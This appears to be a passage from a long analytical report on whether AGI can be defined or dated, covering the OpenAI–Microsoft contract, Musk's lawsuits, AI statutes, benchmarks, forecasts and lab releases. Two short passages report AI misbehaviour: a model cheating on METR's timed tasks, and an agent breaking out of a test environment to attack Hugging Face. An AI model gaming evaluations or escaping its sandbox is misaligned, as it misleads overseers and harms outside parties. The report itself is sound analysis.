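In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. OpenAI was reportedly considering an antitrust complaint against Microsoft, according to Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*. The title quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on companies that award themselves an AGI milestone. The Decoder pointed out that Altman was negotiating a contract that depended on the term AGI when he called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025.

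Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, OpenAI could still declare that it had achieved AGI, but an independent panel of experts now had to verify the declaration. A declaration also became less risky for Microsoft, because it kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived first. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. Some valuable terms still depended on the panel, as a comparison with the amendment of April 2026 shows.

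| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verified AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
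| Where outside developers could get access to OpenAI's models | Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud |

A panel replaces a definition with a procedure. This is common in business. A buyer and seller who can't agree on a firm's value may let an accountant decide, which works because accountants share standards. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies had not disclosed who would sit on the AGI panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant, and Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition. The experts who disagreed about Astra in September 2026 would also have disagreed as a panel, so the choice of members might have determined the verdict.

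The same agreement also set numerical limits on the computing power Microsoft could use for its models if it built on OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before any declaration that AGI had been reached. The companies set these limits well above what the leading models of the time had needed. An engineer can check such a limit while a model is still in training.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract terms had not changed, including the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it (OpenAI, 2026). They did not publish the definition. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI. If the panel agreed, OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, which would also lose its exclusive rights.

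### Dates and a cap

Two months later the companies removed the trigger. Under the amendment OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI can still call a model AGI, but doing so would not change any payment or licence in the announced terms.

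The terms don't suggest that the two companies thought AGI was remote, since they would then have had little reason to keep the clause. They would also have had a strong reason to remove it if they thought AGI was imminent, because a dispute over the panel's verdict could have cost either of them billions.

A cap on payments can reflect the chance of AGI without anyone having to define AGI. Suppose OpenAI would owe Microsoft $10 billion a year for four years, and both sides see a 25 percent chance that a panel will end the payments after two. These figures are invented, because the companies did not announce the size of the real cap. Microsoft can then expect three-quarters of $40 billion plus a quarter of $20 billion, or $35 billion. A fixed total of $35 billion is worth the same on average and removes the risk of a lawsuit. If both sides had thought AGI more likely, they could have agreed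 on a lower cap without changing the rest of the contract.

The renegotiation reportedly began over OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and had little to do with technical progress. Microsoft was concerned that the plan would break their existing contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes personally. Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and stopped paying OpenAI 20 percent of the revenue from its own sales of OpenAI's models. In exchange for its concessions, Microsoft got payments that a declaration of AGI could not stop.

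The clause is good evidence for the framing claim, because the expectation of AGI affected who would own what for almost seven years. Its history also counts against the idea that AGI is a definite target. The two companies had strong incentives to find a test and could afford excellent lawyers, but they ended up using fixed dates instead. This history doesn't tell us how soon a machine will be able to do most human work.

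In September 2026 reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Axios reported that he personally believed it had, but in remarks quoted by Siegler he answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to consider whether such an opinion from OpenAI's president amounted to a declaration. The amendment let him express it without that risk. Astra was also a far better model than anything OpenAI had in 2025, so it is hard to tell how much of Brockman's new frankness came from the change in the contract.

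### Musk's attempt to have a court decide

Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and later started a competing AI company, had tried to use the clause against OpenAI. In his *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), filed in a California court in February 2024, he argued that Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, that GPT-4 was AGI, and that Microsoft therefore had no right to it. He asked the court to rule to that effect, and to make a similar ruling on Q*, a model he believed OpenAI was developing, and other next-generation models.

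Musk's evidence that GPT-4 was AGI was mostly exam results. The model had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on a test of verbal reasoning, and had got 77 percent on an exam for sommeliers. Musk also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. The qualification "yet still incomplete" was a problem for his case, which required GPT-4 to be AGI already.

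Musk's complaint described AGI as a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human", which is mainly a standard of breadth. One could reasonably argue that GPT-4 met that standard, for the reasons Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had given. The argument was much weaker under the 2019 contract, because GPT-4 fell as far short of the contract's definition as it did of the Charter's.

Musk accepted that the board of OpenAI's nonprofit should decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. But after the board fired Altman in November 2023, most of its members resigned, and Altman returned within days. Musk alleged that the new directors lacked expertise in AI and were "ill equipped by design" to make that judgment independently. He was in effect asking a judge to make a decision that the contract had assigned to one of the parties.

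Musk withdrew that case in June 2024 and sued again in federal court in August. In the later filing, which HackerNoon reposted, he still alleged that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI". In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", leaving out autonomy and economic value. OpenAI used the phrase to describe its mission, and no licence depended on it, which may be why a looser wording was good enough.

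By the time the case reached trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, the issue had shifted from the status of GPT-4 to whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The Information reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. Musk's lawyer argued that $38 million in early donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had breached it by becoming a for-profit business, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. In his testimony, Musk recalled an understanding that the for-profit arm would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

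OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours, and Musk said that he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. An appeal over a filing deadline is unlikely to produce a ruling on the meaning of AGI. Judges apply vague words such as "reasonable" with the help of centuries of decided cases, but this case would have been one of the first to deal with "AGI".

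### Statutes

Brockman's opinion that AGI had arrived also triggered no special legal duties. The US government's pre-release review of Astra was voluntary, and the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

Some American legislators want the law to depend on a level of intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. It would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. Legislators have to name these earlier signs because a ban would be of little use if prosecutors had to wait for a superintelligence to test. Microsoft and OpenAI, by contrast, could wait until AGI existed and then argue about it.

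The magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Any list of early signs carries this risk. If legislators describe only traits that no current system has, the ban may come into effect too late, but milder traits would cover products already on sale. The objection is strong against anyone who presents the bill as a ban only on future technology. It is weaker against the bill's sponsors, who also want to pause advanced AI development and may accept covering some existing systems. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, but this too needs a threshold. Earlier OpenAI models helped to supervise Astra's training, and a statute would have to specify how much help of that kind is a crime.

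California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids having to define AGI by regulating on the basis of size. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The law also defines "catastrophic risk" numerically, as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure, according to a November 2026 summary by The Paypers, a trade publication.

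A developer can estimate before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of text fragments in the training data, then multiply by six. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion fragments would need about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. With 16 trillion fragments it would fall just below, though hardly any users would notice the difference.

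A fixed computing threshold can become outdated as the abilities it stands for change. In the December 2026 post on pacing the frontier, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those would not be frontier models under California's definition. A revenue threshold is easier to check and less likely to become outdated, but a small company with a dangerous model would escape the duties that depend on it. The California legislature expected the definitions to need updating, and from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review them every year and recommend changes.

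## Does the record of AI progress support a near-term target?

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. Their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems on 8 September 2026. Todd (2026) cites the survey in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and admits giving such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

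AI reached this theorem-proving milestone less than two years after the researchers made their forecasts, and almost three decades before their median date. This is strong evidence that AI is progressing faster than the field expected, but weaker evidence that AGI is near, because AGI means competence across most cognitive work and proving theorems, though difficult, is only one kind.

### Proofs and calculations

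The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's proof shows that it can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Another AI proof settled an old conjecture about percolation. In an infinite grid where each link is opened at random with the same probability, the open links form an infinite connected network above some critical probability. Mathematicians had conjectured that no such network exists exactly at the critical value, and the proof covers grids of every dimension from two up. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites both results, which have formal versions that a computer can check step by step.

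Nobody can train a model on the answer to an open problem, so such proofs avoid the usual complaint about benchmarks. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the people who prompted AI agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise, so no expert was guiding the agents in those cases. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？* (roughly, "Is 'superintelligence' near?"), argue that the year's mathematical results turned out to be less novel than they looked once experts examined them. They may well be right about some of the smaller theorems. But a proof that only combines known methods still solves the problem, and if the problem is famous, people who had those methods had already failed to solve it.

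The best AI models now solve almost all of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check, so the test can measure little further progress. The best model scored 40.7 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, and Todd puts the best score in September 2026 at 94 percent. Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

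Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether the same was true of theoretical physics. They asked specialists for the hardest problems in their own areas with answers that could be checked but not guessed, and that nobody had published. They collected 50, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while an expert in a neighbouring field would need much longer. In one, the solver has to find an earlier calculation about black holes in five dimensions, rework it for four, and write a program to solve the resulting equations. Chandra and colleagues turned every answer into numbers so that grading would not depend on opinion.

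With access to the web, Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of $2.33. Without it, Astra still solved 46, which suggests that the model had memorised much of the research literature. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way, and the two open-weight models, DeepSeek and GLM, solved 27 and 21 with the web. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. The one problem that no model solved gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it.

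Each agent took the test only once, and some contributors had used AI tools on their own problems, so an answer may have leaked. More importantly, the collection contains no major open problems. Chandra and colleagues call the problems it does contain "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. They argue that agents this good at calculation have not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics because calculation comes late in research, after somebody has chosen a theory, found a question worth asking and turned it into something calculable. Their impression, which they admit is not a measurement, is that agents rarely switch to an easier, equally interesting problem when they get stuck, and that when asked for new problems they focus on details a physicist would find uninteresting.

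### How METR measures a time horizon

The most quoted measure of progress on longer work comes from METR. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from a task's length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this length as the agent's 50 percent time horizon.

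The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the task's length, h the time horizon, and b a number for how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose that h is 40 hours, a working week, and b is 1. The agent then has an 80 percent chance on tasks of 10 hours and a 99 percent chance only on tasks of about 24 minutes. (METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.) An employer who can't tolerate failures would care much more about the 24 minutes than the 40 hours.

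In March 2025 METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would have reached roughly five hours by September 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra can instead finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. That rate multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, compared with 3.3 at the earlier rate.

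The exact time horizon reported for any recent model is unreliable. Earlier in 2026, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, so a few successes or failures could change a strong model's result a lot. In June, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 if cheating counted as success. METR endorsed none of these estimates. The update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November added much longer tasks, which should make the measurements more reliable.

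The tasks also differ from most jobs in that they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR times people who know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and somebody who knows the code might need much less. METR expects that horizons across all paid work would differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within the test, a task's length is only a rough guide to its difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

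METR's November update also tested the models' judgment, and they did badly. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The likely reason is that labs train models with reinforcement learning, which works well when a computer can check the answer at once, and a computer can't do that for whether a research direction was worth choosing. These results agree with what Chandra and colleagues noticed in physics, and they matter for AGI because so much professional work is deciding what to do.

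### AI research inside the labs

The labs' most definite target is the automated researcher, so AI's contribution to their own research is especially good evidence. METR studied that contribution in 2026, with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. Its researchers concluded that Anthropic's models had improved at about twice the earlier rate since October 2025, and that most of the current speed-up probably came from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a central estimate of about 1.9 times for the speed-up, with a range from 1.3 to 3.

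*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that doubling the rate of AI progress takes about ten times as much research labour. Models improve because labs use more computing power for training and find better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computers to run experiments. In a simple model that weights labour and computing equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a threefold gain requires nine times the labour. Cotra's range at this stage is four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the estimate to about ten. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

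The two numbers agree, but neither is very reliable. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and a different weight for computing power would change it a lot. As for the staff, METR (2026) warned in May that an earlier Anthropic survey on model use was little evidence of overall risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Outsiders cannot check the rest of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

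Doubling the speed is still far from having AI do research without people. METR (2026) judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on checkable tasks but probably could not fully automate AI research. Latent Space reports that Pachocki, at OpenAI, called Astra the automated research intern he had wanted, so by his own judgment OpenAI met its target on time.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

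If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. But Naam also found that the gap widened from June to October, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did. This record covers only four months at one company, and some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. If the trend continues, though, forecasts that rely on METR's curve will be wrong by much more than 18 months.

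Naam's figures are compatible with METR's report on Anthropic, because a researcher can work far faster by handing off fifty short jobs a day to a model, even if that model could not handle a project alone for a month.

### Work without an answer key

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work in November 2026. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index of overall ability. Epoch is one research organisation, and it set the standard itself. Still, it has no obvious reason to mark AI down, and people who do a job are well placed to judge whether the work is good enough.

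Programming, where the models are strongest after mathematics, has a similar gap between passing a test and doing the job. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the automatic tests in one popular benchmark. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 when maintainers judged the work. Models have improved a great deal since then, but no single model is best at everything. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software.

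Reliability is a problem in office work too. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 72.6 percent of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. At a 72.6 percent success rate, a job that requires three such tasks to succeed has a 38 percent chance of being completed, assuming that failures are independent. A person who checks each step can rescue most of the jobs that would otherwise fail.

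These results barely cover two other abilities, learning on the job and physical work. METR compares models with new hires, but a new hire becomes an experienced colleague within months, and the horizon does not measure whether a model can do the same. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which is the clearest result on learning on the job but is more than a year old. Being able to prove theorems does not enable a model to do physical work such as fitting a boiler or turning a patient in bed, and definitions limited to cognitive work leave such jobs out. OpenAI's Charter sets no such limit, so whether a system with no body could meet its standard depends on how one counts economically valuable work.

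Adoption has also been slow, and Altman admitted in August 2026 that he had underestimated how slow it would be. But it was faster than most members of one forecasting panel expected. They predicted that people would use AI in 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent, according to Todd.

### Who forecast well

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. Todd has a stake in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But the forecasts have dates and numbers, and he counts several of his own among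 the failures.

Other evaluations of AI forecasts are more mixed. Epoch AI found that the median answer in a survey about 2025 was nearly exact for FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low for a cybersecurity test. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five due by August, only the prediction of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's predictions from spring 2026.

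| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (median in the survey Epoch AI reviewed) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September |
| Simple computer-use tasks (OSWorld), end of 2025 | 60% (median in the survey Epoch AI reviewed) | 72.6% |
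| METR's 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Yes (Musk) | Missed |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Yes (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive) | Missed |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Yes (Altman) | Missed |

Forecasters have mostly been too cautious about AI's scores on problems with checkable answers. The forecasts that proved too optimistic were mostly about jobs, including the oldest forecast in the ledger, Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. METR and Epoch found the same division among tasks. This pattern suggests that Todd's headline is right about capabilities but overstates their use, although Todd correctly predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while.

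Cotra had a similar experience with the predictions for 2026 she made in January. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast of the 50 percent time horizon looked clearly too conservative by early March.

It is harder to judge the 2025 survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI. Nothing since has refuted their view, because no system has met an agreed definition of AGI. It is also unclear what would refute it. Labs did scale up their models, but they also got large gains from reinforcement learning, from giving models more time to reason, and from better software around them. Believers in scaling and sceptics would disagree about whether some of these gains came from new methods. AI researchers' poor record on the Millennium problems is a reason to discount their confidence, though it doesn't show that they were wrong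 about AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a much more precise question in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters expect it slightly earlier, in 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough overall chance of 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

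These dates are far later than any the labs discuss, partly because the bar is so high. A system that outperformed nearly all professionals would still fail if it fell short in one occupation, such as dentists' receptionist. The panel's near-term forecasts may also be too cautious. Before its survey closed, METR measured an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, close to what the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

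People who extrapolate from AI research itself arrive at much earlier dates. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, depicted superintelligence arriving in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, later revised that figure to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the run from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected it to take longer, before counting any help from AI, because growth in computing power and staff should slow. So far, the scenario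 has been wrong by a smaller factor than most sober forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics, although many readers took it for science fiction.

### AI as a normal technology

The most serious alternative to these readings accepts that the models are improving quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both of these from adoption, which can happen only as fast as institutions change. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the building and the work around many small motors, which took about forty years. A hospital that buys an AI system must likewise change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes, and better test scores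 for a new model don't speed up that work.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the economic effects would come slowly, that models would be less useful in practice than their scores suggested, and that people would stay in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. The first prediction has held so far. Todd, who disagrees with them about much else, saw no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. The second has held well, to judge by Epoch's test and Naam's figures, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. It is too early to judge the third, but for now people still have work supervising models whose output needs checking.

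However, slow economic effects are weak evidence for the overall view in *AI as Normal Technology*, because most people who expect AGI soon also predicted them. The two sides disagree more about AI research. If AI is a normal technology, AI research should hit bottlenecks as other industries do, such as slow experiments and ideas that get harder to find. But a frontier lab has few of the obstacles that slow AI adoption in a hospital. It can use a new model the day training finishes, its staff want to use it, and no regulator has to approve each use. METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic is the best evidence so far that AI can speed up its own development while the rest of the economy barely changes. *AI as Normal Technology* could therefore be right that hospitals will adopt AI slowly but wrong about how soon labs will have much stronger models.

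Another complication is that customers are buying AI faster than superforecasters expected. In July 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed the superforecasters' estimate for the end of the year. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that factory owners also bought electric motors long before they knew how to use them.

The record supports near-term engineering targets for the specific abilities that benchmarks measure. If the METR trend continues, a model should manage month-long software tasks by about the middle of 2027, since a month is about two doublings longer than a week. A lab can plan for that and check whether it happened. It can't use the same curve to date AGI, because METR's tasks are nearly all in computing and no length of software task corresponds to the ability to do most cognitive work. Progress on FrontierMath was even faster and reached a nearly perfect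 score, but models still could not design a useful evaluation. A steep curve shows fast progress only on what it measures. For AGI, the most useful curve would show how many ordinary jobs a model can do to an employer's satisfaction. On Epoch's small version of that test, the best models of November 2026 had not yet passed for a single job.

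## Do the labs release what they say they are building?

None of the models in Epoch's test did a job to the standard of an employee, yet the companies that make them describe aims far beyond one job, and they don't agree on what to call those aims. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, told reporters that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, committed his company to "building full general intelligence", according to Fortune (2025). By the summer of 2025 Meta was working on "personal superintelligence", which Alberto Romero calls an oxymoron in *Inside the AI Industry's Plot to Kill AGI* (2025). Anthropic's Dario Amodei has "always disliked" the term AGI, Gizmodo reports, and writes about "powerful AI" instead. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI introduced the term "humanist superintelligence" for very advanced AI that stays in the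 service of people.

The companies' releases in the year to December 2026 have more in common than these names suggest.

| Company | Stated aim, in its preferred term | Main releases | Withheld or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI, and from 2026 a "personal AGI" for everyone | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra; the coding agent Codex; the personal agents called Dots | Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities |
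| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5; Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations only; some requests to Fable go to a weaker model |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | Gemini 4 | The weights of its Gemini models |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" | Four versions of the model Muse Spark; the personal agent Muse | The weights of the first Muse Spark |
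| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | OpenAI's models, through Azure and Copilot; a study of a medical diagnosis system | The study used simulated cases, not live patients |

"Personal superintelligence" and "personal AGI" have both led to an agent that acts as one person's assistant. According to the broadcaster CNA, Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. The details about Meta's models deserve some caution because they come from *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post that draws on SiliconAngle and The Next Web. According to the post, Meta did not publish the weights of the first Muse Spark in April, planned to publish those of version 1.2, and in September had not decided whether to publish those of version 1.3, which one independent index ranked behind only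 two Claude models.

In October 2026 Microsoft AI wrote about its diagnosis system under the title "Building Medical Superintelligence", which describes the system poorly. The system was right in 83 percent of very hard cases, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. That is a high level of performance, but the system only diagnoses illnesses, so it is closer to AlphaGo than to AGI on DeepMind's grid.

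### What the labs hold back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to secure their own software, because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Customers complained about refusals. In early September Anthropic released versions whose safeguards intervene in 85 percent fewer medical and biology questions and, for some users, in about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

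That same week OpenAI was tightening its restrictions. It had slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, and it rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given that rating. According to Axios, such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. The version of Astra that went on sale reviews and patches code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a flaw by using it to break in. OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction for defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

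A warning that a product is too dangerous to sell freely is also good publicity. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Fortune (2026) notes that some people called the incident a marketing stunt. The best evidence against this suspicion comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no investors to attract. It reported in December that Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start, but the institute still considers the result to support the "critical" rating. The evidence on Mythos Preview is more mixed. Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws and an unclear gain in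 finding them.

So at least some of these restrictions are a response to real abilities. Those abilities are very strong in one field, cybersecurity, where a computer can immediately check whether an attack worked. This doesn't show that either company is holding back a machine that can do most cognitive work.

### OpenAI's words and products since 2025

Altman wrote on his blog in January 2025 that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Futurism objected that the claim suited a company whose business depended on more money and computing power. The same month, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" in an interview with Bloomberg, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He also tried to calm rumours on X that OpenAI had already achieved AGI in secret, as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (2025).

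Both statements can be true, since someone could know how to build what people used to mean by AGI and still find the term sloppy. But nobody can check the claim to know how to build it unless Altman says which traditional understanding he meant, and OpenAI alone had used at least three.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because rapid progress had made the concept harder to define, according to a repost of CNBC's report by Newsio (2025). Others in the industry were also becoming less enthusiastic about the term. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, called AGI marketing "hypnosis", according to Gizmodo. Altman continued to make forecasts, however, predicting in an interview that by 2030 there would be extraordinarily capable models doing things people cannot do themselves (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

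OpenAI then launched Sora as a video app at the end of September 2025 and the Atlas web browser in October, and in January 2026 it announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. When Stratechery asked Altman in October 2025 for one idea that would explain all the new products and infrastructure deals, he began by saying that OpenAI was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence" (*An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*). His use of three terms for the aim suggests that he did not much care about the differences between them.

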